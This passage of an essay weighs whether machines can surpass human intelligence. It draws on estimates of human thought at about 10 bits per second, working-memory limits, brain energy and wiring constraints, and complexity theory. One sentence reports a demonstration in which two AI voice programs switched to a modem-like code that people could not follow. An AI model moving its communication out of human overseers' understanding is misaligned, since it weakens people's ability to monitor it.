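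Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. To repair it, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that this behaviour in particular is too hard to learn. One could look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, nobody can learn to predict what a person will write when encoding a message with a secret random key, but we learn nothing interesting about minds from this. A repair would also have to deal with learning methods that happen to suit the problem, as the networks that first did well on ImageNet suited natural images. Guerzhoy has not proved that human-like AI is feasible, or claimed to.

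The same gap limits what Adams can conclude from complexity theory, because a class of problems can be intractable as a whole even if particular cases within it are easy.

Even a sound version of the theorem would have little bearing on superintelligence. Under its definition, a program succeeds when it does what a person might do, so a winning chess move that no person would consider is a failure. van Rooij and colleagues write "human(-like or -level)" as though the two went together, but a machine can reach human level without being human-like. A limit on imitating people doesn't apply to a machine that learns from the results of its own actions, as game-playing programs do when they practise against themselves.

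*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues on different grounds that AGI is impossible. It holds that no model can capture the behaviour of human beings, who are complex systems, or of the open-ended environments in which they act. These environments are "non-ergodic", which means roughly that past averages don't reliably predict the future. But people manage without accurate models of themselves or their surroundings. If a person can run a business without a model that captures the economy, the lack of such a model can't be what prevents a machine from doing it.

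### One person is the wrong unit

Theories of natural intelligence may be more useful for deciding what to compare machines with. Bakshi draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argued in 2015 that people owe their success to a "collective brain". In his account, people copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations, so each person starts with methods nobody could have invented alone. Henrich's evidence includes small, isolated populations that lost their ancestors' technologies after the social networks that passed on complex skills broke down. That breakdown can explain the loss without assuming that individuals became less intelligent.

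Edwin Hutchins found something similar on a smaller scale when he studied navigation on ships. The work of calculating the ship's position is spread across the crew, their instruments and their procedures, and no one person does all of it. A test that took a navigator away from the charts and the rest of the crew would not measure how well people navigate.

If this is right, "smarter than the best human" is ambiguous, because a person alone in a room with no books is a much weaker competitor than the same person with a library, a computer and colleagues. A machine trained on a large part of what people have written already draws on the products of the collective brain. If it beats an isolated expert, the result may mainly reflect its access to far more recorded knowledge. A stricter test would compare the machine with a research institute or a firm, with the same tools available to both.

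That is a much higher bar, and a machine could be a superintelligence by the usual definition without meeting it. But machines can also work in groups, and a fair contest with an institute might allow thousands of copies, so the argument doesn't show that people are safely ahead. It does show that forecasters have to specify which people they are comparing machines with, and that one person is often the wrong comparison for predicting effects on the world.

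Bakshi makes the stronger claim that a general intelligence may have to take part in building knowledge, as well as have access to the results. A model trained on court judgments has never written a judgment that later judges cited. But this is due to how people have used machines, which can change. Mathematicians who build on results found with AI have arguably already begun to include machines in this work.

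The case for embodiment is similar. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients who had lost the bodily signals that normally guide choices. They could still reason logically but consistently made poor decisions. Bakshi also points out that robots controlled by language models learn in the opposite order from humans, acquiring words first and a body later. Both observations are good reasons to think that human intelligence depends on a body, but they don't show that a machine has to reach good decisions in the same way. Bakshi agrees that the evidence doesn't support that stronger claim.

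### Progress without a theory

The obvious reply to all these critics is that engineers have built chess programs and language models without a theory of intelligence. They could measure whether each version was better than the last and keep the changes that worked, just as farmers bred faster horses for thousands of years before anyone understood heredity. Van Rooij and colleagues criticise "makeism", their word for the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. They are right that people can build something without understanding it, but this also means that a lack of understanding need not stop anyone from building a mind.

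Landgrebe and Smith answer that the measurements are unreliable. They attribute rising scores to test questions that leaked into training data, badly made tests and companies that optimise for the tests. These problems are real and make many individual scores hard to trust. But they are a less convincing explanation for results on unfamiliar games that the testers kept private, and they do not explain a chess program's victories.

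In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and suggests borrowing some from psychologists who study babies and animals. The interview mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but he did it by noticing small changes in the questioner's posture, so his answers didn't show that he could do arithmetic.

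A psychologist exposed the error by having people ask Hans questions they couldn't answer themselves, which Hans then got wrong. This took a careful experiment but no theory of how horses think. Researchers can often test machines the same way, by changing whatever they suspect the machine is relying on and seeing whether it still succeeds. So it is too strict to demand a complete theory before saying what an existing machine can do.

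This view has more force against forecasts. People used thermometers for more than a century before physicists worked out what heat is, and the readings were useful. But physicists needed a theory of heat to explain why nothing can be colder than about −273 °C. Similarly, measurements of AI can show that machines have improved and have passed people at particular tasks, but not whether the improvement will continue or which untested abilities will come with it.

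The same is true of forecasts that machines will stop at or near human level, which are also claims about minds that don't exist yet. The theories behind these forecasts have so far failed to establish a ceiling. Both sides could make progress without a full theory by finding out why people fail at particular tasks. If people do badly at a task because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, a machine with more working memory should do better, but it will also fail if the task needs more computation than any physical device could perform.

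## What experiments show about the limits of human thought

Psychologists have measured the speed and capacity of human thought for the better part of a century. To compare tasks as different as typing and memorizing playing cards, they count in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so it takes $\log_2 N$ bits to pick out one of $N$ equally likely possibilities. Someone who does this in $t$ seconds has a throughput of

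$$R=\frac{\log_2 N}{t}$$

bits per second.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. They ran no new experiments. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng didn't believe the figure at first and went through a century of published measurements before accepting it.

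Their first example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. With five characters to a word and 1 bit to a character, the typist's throughput is

$$2\times 5\times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that someone who knows the preceding English text has only about 1 bit of uncertainty about the next character. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry almost 4.8 bits, but English is very predictable. Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

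The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text. Throughput counts only differences that matter to the task, so it has no definite value until someone specifies the task.

Typing speed might be limited only by how fast fingers can move, so Zheng and Meister also looked at blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, where competitors study the cube before putting on a blindfold and solving it. In 2023 Tommy Cherry studied a cube for about 5.5 seconds and solved it in a little over 7 more. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Solving the cube didn't take much longer than studying it, which suggests that his hands weren't much slower than his perception.

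Other measurements in their survey include:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing random 0s and 1s for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lit lamp | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
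| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30–50 |

The highest figures are about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is a rough order of magnitude. Some of the high figures are also less reliable. The reading figure is based on the assumption that the eyes take in seven to nine letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute, which comes to about 20 bits per second by the arithmetic used for typing. Zheng and Meister say the speech figure still includes much redundancy. The object recognition figure comes from half-second glimpses, and people may not be able to sustain that rate.

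Experiments on narrower abilities give figures in a similar range. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated that cognitive control, the ability to select what to attend to, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. *Vision* (2025) cites findings from the 1950s that people can recognize about 40 bits of visual information per second. People probably make deliberate use of between a few bits and a few tens of bits per second.

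### The billion bits going in

The figure for the senses comes mostly from the eye. Each eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect coloured light, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second per eye. Dividing a billion by ten gives a ratio of 100 million, which Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

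The ratio depends on where one measures. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second from the eye to the brain. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about 10 million, based on recordings from guinea pigs, which still gives a ratio of one million.

The two numbers also measure different things. Lappin and Bell argue in *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* (2021) that information is a relation between two systems and can't be counted in one alone. The figure for cones describes how closely a cell's voltage follows the light, and the figure for typing describes how closely the keystrokes follow a manuscript. A person can discard most of the information from the cones and still type the manuscript perfectly.

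Machines discard information in the same way. AlexNet, an early image-recognition program, sorted photographs into a thousand categories, reducing about 1.2 million bits of image to a 10-bit answer. Choosing the right category took a great deal of computation, so a low rate of output doesn't mean that a system is doing little processing.

### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected in a published comment that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of the comment, movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called the argument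 about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

Studies of dance give some idea of how much higher the rate might be. Roos, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2011), in *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More*, had a professional dancer perform ballet sequences twice, as exactly as she could, while cameras tracked 37 markers on her body. Whatever she could repeat must have been under her control, whereas accidental wobbles would differ between performances. For one measured feature, such as the height of a wrist, the controlled information per second is approximately

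$$-\frac{F}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

where $F$ is the number of frames per second and $\rho$ is the correlation between the unpredictable parts of the two performances. At 120 frames a second, a correlation of 0.5 gives about 25 bits per second. After adding up the features and correcting for overlap between them, Roos and colleagues arrived at totals from 640 to 1,653 bits per second.

Those totals are probably too high, because linked body parts tend to move together, as a wrist does with its elbow. Oulasvirta, Roos and colleagues (2013) found in *Information Capacity of Full-Body Movements* that correcting better for such links typically reduced the result by a factor of two to four. One segment of a slow dance came to about 160 bits per second. About half a millimetre of measurement noise at the toe could halve the result. Even so, 160 bits per second is sixteen times Zheng and Meister's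 figure.

The dancer had rehearsed, so she didn't have to decide on each movement afresh. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) suggests that people update their goals slowly, and that trained movements, reflexes and the body turn each goal into much richer behavior. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn, while the fingers adjust their grip continuously. On this account, the rates of 10 and 160 bits per second can both be right, because the first measures choices and the second measures controlled movement.

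Zheng and Meister answer a related objection, that people might absorb far more than they can report. They consider kittens raised among vertical stripes. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned only that edges fall within about 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits. This reply works well for very simple regularities, but it is less convincing for learning to recognize hundreds of faces, and it doesn't address the control of movement.

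People may also think faster than they can act. Elon Musk has described a brain implant as a way to communicate faster than fingers allow, but Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate through one at about 10 bits per second. Jiang agrees that choosing what to express may remain slow, but points out that all the existing estimates come from people acting through their ordinary bodies. It is not yet known whether the brain forms plans faster than the body can carry them out.

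### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and use at one moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan later argued that the true limit is closer to four, because people in Miller's kind of experiment can remember more by silently rehearsing items or grouping them. When experimenters prevent both, people remember fewer.

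The items are chunks, meaning groups that a person has learned to treat as one unit. The letters C, A and T are one chunk to someone who reads English but three separate drawings to someone who doesn't know the alphabet. Xie and Alanwar note that chess masters remember positions by recognizing familiar groups of pieces, which novices can't do.

The number of bits a person can remember can therefore vary even if the number of chunks is fixed. Seven random binary digits carry 7 bits. A 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, so five of them chosen at random carry about 77 bits. Most people can repeat either list, but the second carries eleven times as much information because the person has spent years learning the words.

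Mathematicians extend this trick with definitions. Xie and Alanwar describe an analysis of Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Replacing every term in a definition with its own definition, down to the basics, makes the length grow exponentially with the number of layers, whereas the length stays roughly constant if the terms are left in place. A mathematician can thus work with an idea that would fill a book if written out in full, as long as someone has found the right definitions.

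A machine with a much larger working memory would have an obvious advantage on problems where nobody has found good chunks. A lawyer would struggle to hold in mind a contract with forty clauses that all affect one another, and a machine that could consider all forty together might find conflicts the lawyer would miss. The advantage would be smaller where people already have good chunks, so tests of raw memory span can't show how much a larger memory would help with real problems.

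### One decision at a time

People take longer to choose when they have more options. In 1952 William Hick showed people between two and ten lamps and asked them to press the key that matched the one that lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. *Artificial Stupidity* states this result, known as Hick's law, in terms of information: reaction time rises in proportion to the uncertainty among the options. At about 5 bits per second, doubling the number of lamps adds roughly a fifth of a second to reaction time.

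People also respond more slowly when they have to make two decisions at nearly the same time. In the standard experiment, a person responds to two signals in quick succession, for example by pressing a key for a light and naming the pitch of a tone. The closer together the signals come, the longer the second response takes. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

A common explanation is that people can perceive two things at once but have to make decisions one at a time. Suppose each task needs 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 150 to choose a response and 100 to carry it out, so either task alone takes 350 milliseconds. If the tone comes 50 milliseconds after the light, the person has heard it 150 milliseconds after the light appeared but is still deciding about the light until 250 milliseconds. The second decision has to wait 100 milliseconds, so the response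 to the tone takes 450 milliseconds instead of 350.

People also handle one thing at a time in longer tasks. At a party, they can follow one conversation through the noise but not several at once. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all in parallel would have a large advantage. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would make the gap between senses and behaviour less striking, and called our inability to have them "a deep mystery".

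Many psychologists say that tasks compete for a limited resource in the brain, but Zheng and Meister object that nobody has convincingly identified the resource. They favour an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems probably steered small animals towards food and away from danger, and since an animal can only be in one place, it only had to choose one direction at a time. Human thought may have inherited this limit. Memory champions who imagine walking through a familiar building and leaving each item in a different spot may be using the same old navigation machinery.

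If this is right, thinking about one thing at a time is an accident of our ancestry, and a machine wouldn't need to share that limit. But the explanation is speculative, and the limit may also have benefits for people. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes how a driver looks from the mirrors to the speedometer and back, needing different information each time. He suggests the brain's complexity may serve this rapid switching. A car also has only one steering wheel, so the driver would have to settle on one action even if they could think about several things at once.

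### How much data people learn from

People learn a great deal from seemingly little data. By age 20, a person has heard and read between 30 million and 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar estimate is three to five orders of magnitude less than the training data of a large language model. Griffiths (2020) calculates in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that someone speaking nonstop would need more than 5,000 years to recite the text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model.

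Children learn from more than words, though, and may take in more data overall than language models do. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the text in the largest training sets.

Zheng and Meister's figures lead to the opposite conclusion. At 10 bits per second, a person learning day and night would take in about 160 megabytes in four years, roughly one six-millionth of LeCun's estimate, and less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. The estimates differ because LeCun counts the information that reaches the eyes, while Zheng and Meister count what a person can use. Nobody knows how much of the rest leaves a lasting trace in the brain.

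People blind from birth make it doubtful that the quantity of visual data explains much. They miss nearly all the data in LeCun's estimate, yet they learn language and can reason about things they have never seen. Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals, and differ mainly about colour. They have touch and hearing, but these senses carry much less information than sight.

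Children also get a head start from evolution, which Griffiths compares to training on more data before birth. Evolution favored people who could learn to recognize a tiger from a few examples, because anyone who needed thousands would have been killed first. But everything evolution passes on through the genes has to fit into a genome of about 3 billion letters, which at 2 bits per letter is less than a gigabyte. That is too small for a large store of facts, so evolution's contribution must consist largely of good ways of learning.

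Griffiths calls such built-in tendencies inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that affects what a learner concludes. A machine can also acquire them from experience, so the models that learned ARC-AGI-3's games in few moves may have done so because they had already trained on a vast amount of text.

### Abilities that come from limits

Griffiths argues that human intelligence has the form it does because people have limited time, computation and communication. Nobody gets a million hours of experience, each person has only one brain, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

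He traces a familiar human ability to each limit. Short lives make it valuable to learn from few examples. Limited computation makes it valuable to break a problem into parts and solve them separately. And because people can't copy what they know, they need language and teaching to pass it on, and institutions such as scientific journals to accumulate it across generations.

The Rubik's cube is his clearest example of the second limit. Computers have shown that 20 moves are enough to solve any cube, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that storing them takes a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, working through intermediate goals such as completing one side. Their method fits in a short booklet and is far easier to learn and explain. Go experts have similarly found some machine moves alien because the moves serve no goal the experts can recognize and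 offer only a small expected advantage many moves later.

Psychologists call a way of thinking resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and computing power. *Less is More* (2025) takes a similar view, treating the brain's limits as a principle that favours simple and economical design. In a simple version of the theory, a person should use the strategy

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[U(s)]-c\,t(s)\bigr)$$

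where $\mathbb{E}[U(s)]$ is the expected benefit of strategy $s$, $t(s)$ is how long it takes and $c$ is the cost of each minute of thought.

Suppose a traveller can save £5 by comparing every train fare for ten minutes, or £3 by checking one website for a minute. If a minute of the traveller's time is worth £1, the thorough search loses £5 and the quick one gains £2. If a minute is worth 10p, the thorough search gains £4 and the quick one £2.90. Checking one website can therefore be a sensible choice rather than a careless one, but someone who gives up less by spending time thinking should search more thoroughly.

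Carlsmith and others argue that a mind free of the brain's constraints could think better than any person. That may well be right, but it would not necessarily think like a human with more capacity. A machine that can search to the end of a problem has less need to find useful intermediate goals, and one that can copy its knowledge to other machines has less need to learn how to teach. Such a machine could be better than people at solving cubes but worse at explaining how to solve them.

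Extra resources should in principle never make a mind worse, because it could keep using its old strategies. But a machine has only the strategies its training produced, and if nothing in that training rewarded using few resources, it may never have learned the economical methods people use. Engineers can deliberately encourage such methods, for example by rewarding short explanations or by testing a machine on problems with little data, so Griffiths's argument doesn't show that machines must lack these abilities.

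The theory also has weaknesses as an account of people. Griffiths acknowledges that other animals face the same three limits, but none of them has developed science or schools, so the limits alone can't explain human intelligence. And almost any mistake looks sensible if a psychologist is free to assume that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. The theory is more convincing when experimenters change how hard a mistake is to avoid, for example by shortening the time available, and correctly predict which strategy people will switch to.

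### Applying human measurements to machines

Machines don't have to work at human rates. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice programs talking in English recognized each other as machines and switched to a code of modem-like sounds that no person could follow. They also report an experiment with scientific papers, which leave out failed attempts and much detail that would overwhelm a human reader. When AI agents received the full record as a package of code, evidence and attempted approaches, their accuracy in answering questions about the research rose from 72.4 to 93.7 per cent, and their success in reproducing results rose from 57.4 to 64.4 per cent.

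High throughput is a poor measure of intelligence. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, choosing one conveys at most 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner, Magnus Carlsen or the best program in the world. The players differ in the quality of their choices. On a well-defined task, throughput counts only output that performs the task, so a program that printed a thousand words of nonsense a second would have none. But a program that wrote competent prose at that speed would have very high throughput without needing to be cleverer than an ordinary writer.

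Zheng and Meister therefore go too far when they predict from growing computing power alone that machines "will excel at any task currently performed by humans." Their prediction is better supported for tasks where speed matters. In some matches of the video game StarCraft, for example, the organizers limit programs to a rate of actions that people can manage. This limit makes sense when testing whether a program has better strategy than a person, but not when testing which would win a real conflict.

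The 10-bit figure may also understate human ability because it leaves out the control of movement, which is probably the fastest thing people do and has been one of the hardest for machines to match. A machine that greatly exceeded human throughput at a keyboard might still fail Wozniak's coffee test.

The experiments measure human limits but don't establish what causes them. If people decide one thing at a time because of how nervous systems happened to evolve, a machine could avoid the limit. But if any mind has to combine its goals, memories and perceptions before it can act consistently, a machine with a thousand parallel trains of thought would face a similar limit whenever it had to choose between them.

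## Which of the brain's physical limits would bind a machine

Whether a machine would share a human limit depends on where the limit comes from. Some limits come from living tissue, such as the energy a neuron needs to send a signal. Others, such as the speed of light, apply to anything that computes with physical parts. Some problems would also be hard for any mind.

### Twenty watts

An adult at rest uses about 100 watts. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of that energy, so it runs on about 20 watts. Communication accounts for 80 per cent of the energy used in the cortex, the folded outer layer on which deliberate thought largely depends.

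In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much activity this budget allows by comparing the energy available to the human cortex with the energy needed for a spike, the electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal. He found that spikes use so much energy that possibly fewer than 1 per cent of cortical neurons can be highly active at once. His figure for the energy per spike was an estimate, so the true share could be higher, but most of the cortex would still have to be fairly quiet at any moment.

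A machine could run all its parts at once if its owner paid for the electricity and cooling. This may be less of an advantage than it sounds, because using a small part of a large system at a time seems to be good design for machines as well as brains. When too many neurons fire together, they cause an epileptic seizure. Engineers choose to leave most of some models idle. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes, which makes it much cheaper to run.

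### Why bigger brains get less for their size

Neurons send their spikes along fibres called axons, and thicker axons carry them faster. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. An axon would have to be about four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast.

If a brain doubled in length, width and height, signals would take twice as long to cross it unless its axons became four times as wide. An axon twice as long and four times as wide has 32 times the volume, but the whole brain has grown only eightfold, so the wiring would soon crowd out everything else. Myelin, a fatty insulation, speeds up many axons with less added volume, but across species, the volume of wiring still grows faster than the volume of the cells it connects.

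Larger brains also can't stay as well connected. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse, so linking every pair directly would take 10,000 times as many connections. Large brains instead group neurons into clusters with few long-distance links between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this division of labour helps a brain cope with its size and doesn't show that it is smarter.

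Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they would also be less reliable. Neurons produce spikes by opening tiny valves called ion channels, which heat can also open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes little difference. Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons 150 to 200 nanometres wide have so few that one accidental opening can set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

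Chips have a similar conflict between size, noise and energy, but engineers can start again with a new design, whereas evolution has to modify the neurons that animals already have. When the newest transistors measured 22 nanometres, Scientific American's article warned that at about 10 nanometres a single stray boron atom would make them unpredictable. Chip makers have since changed the transistor's shape so that it depends much less on added atoms such as boron.

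These constraints make it unlikely that evolution could produce a much better brain from the same parts, though Laughlin expects diminishing returns rather than a hard ceiling. They provide little evidence about how much better a mind made of other parts could be.

### A large primate brain

Primates avoid one of these problems because, as Jon Kaas and colleagues found in 2007, most of their cortical neurons are only slightly larger in species with bigger brains. An owl monkey's brain has twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many neurons. Among rodents, a brain with twice the mass has only 60 per cent more neurons.

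The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples. They found that four human brains averaged 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected in a primate brain of that size. Herculano-Houzel therefore described the human brain in 2009 as a scaled-up primate brain.

This is some evidence that scaling up the same design can produce much greater ability, which is also how companies have improved language models. But neuron counts can't separate the effect of extra neurons from that of language, which may explain most of the gap between people and apes. The total number of neurons is also a poor guide to intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known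 for helping to control movement.

### Evolutionary trade-offs

In a 2011 review of research on cognitive enhancement, Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why, if a few small changes could make people cleverer, evolution hasn't already made them. They argued that gains in one ability often bring losses in another. Stimulants that help people with poor attention can make people with good attention perform worse, and some people with extraordinary memories have trouble forgetting unwanted memories or seeing past the details.

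Their evidence comes from particular drugs and unusual people, so it doesn't show that every improvement has a drawback. Some drawbacks that mattered to our ancestors have also disappeared. A mutation that improved abstract reasoning but required another 300 calories a day could have been fatal in a famine, whereas today a person with it could eat a little more.

A machine would not face the trade-offs that come from food, childbirth and disease. It might still have to trade close concentration against noticing the unexpected, because a system that attends to everything can't give most of its effort to one thing. But its operators could run one copy that concentrates and another that watches for surprises, which a person can't do with one brain.

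### Speed, power and memory in a data centre

The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so their signals take about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second and covers 300 kilometres in that time. A machine as wide as Belgium could therefore send a message from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can.

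Language models typically write tens or hundreds of words a second, which is much faster than a person but far less than the two-million-fold difference in signal speed. Each word requires a huge number of operations, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

The largest AI data centres draw roughly a gigawatt, as much as 50 million brains. Memory is harder to compare because nobody knows exactly how the brain stores memories. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from rat tissue in 2015 that a synapse, a junction between neurons, can store about 4.7 bits. At that rate, a human brain with 100 trillion synapses could store about 60 terabytes. Three racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, which went on sale in 2025, have about that much fast memory on their processors. But working memory, which holds very little at once, limits most human thinking more than storage does.

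Physics does set a minimum energy for computing. Collell and Fauquet (2015), in *Brain activity and cognition*, list the Landauer limit among the classical links between energy and information. It states that erasing one bit takes at least

$$E_{\min}=k_B T\ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, give figures for the supercomputer Frontier that work out at about $1.2\times10^{-11}$ joules per operation. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, Frontier would be using about four million times the minimum. The limit binds every ordinary computer, but engineers are nowhere near it.

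### Does superintelligence need too much energy?

Stiefel and Coggan argue that the brain is so much more efficient than silicon that a superintelligence is highly unlikely without new kinds of hardware. They estimate the power it would need as

$$E_{\text{ASI}}=E_{\text{brain}}\times f\times G\times s$$

Here $E_{\text{brain}}$ is the power of one brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts rather than 20. $f$ is how much less efficient a computer is than a brain, $G$ is the number of people whose combined thinking the machine must match, and $s$ is the factor by which it must surpass them. The paper sets $s$ at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

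The estimate depends almost entirely on $f$, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in molecular detail. Its simulation of 10 million mouse neurons drew 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so a similar simulation would need 2.7 gigawatts. Blue Brain's computer also took more than eight hours to simulate one second, about 30,000 times slower than a living brain. Stiefel and Coggan multiply an efficiency ratio of $9\times10^8$ by this slowdown to get $f=2.7\times10^{13}$.

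But 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is only $2.25\times10^8$. The higher ratio comes from their mouse comparison, and using the human figures throughout makes every result a quarter as large. They also accept that a machine might imitate the brain's functions without its biological detail, which could make it a thousand times more efficient. The table compares the results with the 1.2 trillion watts that American power stations could generate in 2022.

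| Assumptions | Power needed (watts) | Multiple of US capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Three times all 8 billion people | $7.8\times10^{24}$ | 6.5 trillion |
| Three times one person | $9.7\times10^{14}$ | 810 |
| Three times one person, human figures for $f$ | $2.4\times10^{14}$ | 200 |
| The same, with a thousandfold gain in efficiency | $2.4\times10^{11}$ | 0.2 |

The highest figure is about 2 per cent of the Sun's total output. The lowest would be extremely expensive but not physically absurd. Most of the difference comes from requiring the machine to match the combined thinking of all 8 billion people alive, much of which goes into everyday tasks. The usual definition of superintelligence requires the machine only to beat the best people.

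Stiefel and Coggan also assume that a machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. They agree that the machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". But simulating an object can take far more computation than the object itself performs. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would take a powerful computer, even though the calculator does almost no computation when it adds two numbers.

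Existing machines give another reason to doubt the estimate. Under the original assumptions, a machine equal to one person would need about 270 times US capacity. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains as human-level intelligence. But even if a domain such as mathematical research took only a thousandth of the brain's computation, a machine would need about a quarter of US capacity to do it, far more than all the country's data centres use. Language models running in those data centres have already produced mathematical results that specialists had sought for decades.

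A more modest argument is that AI's energy use is rising too fast. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* describes AI as already hitting a wall, with exponential growth in energy use for "very incremental gains in function". That growth could slow progress, but it doesn't limit how intelligent a machine can be. A machine that needed a kilowatt to do the work of one engineer would be 50 times less efficient than a brain, but it would cost about 10 pence an hour to power at 10 pence per kilowatt-hour. Energy would limit how many such machines a company could run.

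### Problems that are hard for any mind

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow considers the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but even 1,000 people can form more than $10^{263}$ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

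A problem belongs to the class P if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as $n^2$. It belongs to NP if someone can check a proposed solution that quickly. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P, and it was still open on 3 December 2026. Tens of thousands of problems are linked so that a fast method for any one of them would provide a fast method for all the others.

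Fortnow believes that P and NP are different. If he is right, greater computing power would help little with the worst cases of these problems. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every setting of $n$ on-off switches. There are $2^n$ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work. A computer 50 million times as powerful could handle only about 25 more switches in the same time.

This would limit a machine's lead over people on such puzzles, but it wouldn't hold machines to human level, because people face the same difficulty. The limit also concerns worst cases and exact answers. Delivery firms, for example, plan good routes without proving they are the shortest. Fortnow points out that even if P and NP are different, programs could still work well on the cases people care about.

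In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a similar limit. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that it concerns the permanent of an $n\times n$ table of numbers. To find the permanent, you multiply together one number from each row, with no two from the same column, then add up the products for every possible choice. The proofs show that any general method using only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. No machine limited to those operations can avoid this, however intelligent it is. Ordinary computers can also use other operations, so the result doesn't settle P versus NP.

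Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and thinks nobody has a good approach. A reader named Patrick replied to his post that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. Patrick added that people could once have been just as pessimistic about Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler made it.

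### A limit that fell by 0.0008

Many supposed limits on computing are only conjectures, based on decades of failure to do better. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to $n^2$ for a list of $n$ numbers. Researchers had found only slight improvements, which left the exponent at 2. Many treated that exponent as a true limit and used it to argue that other problems must be hard too.

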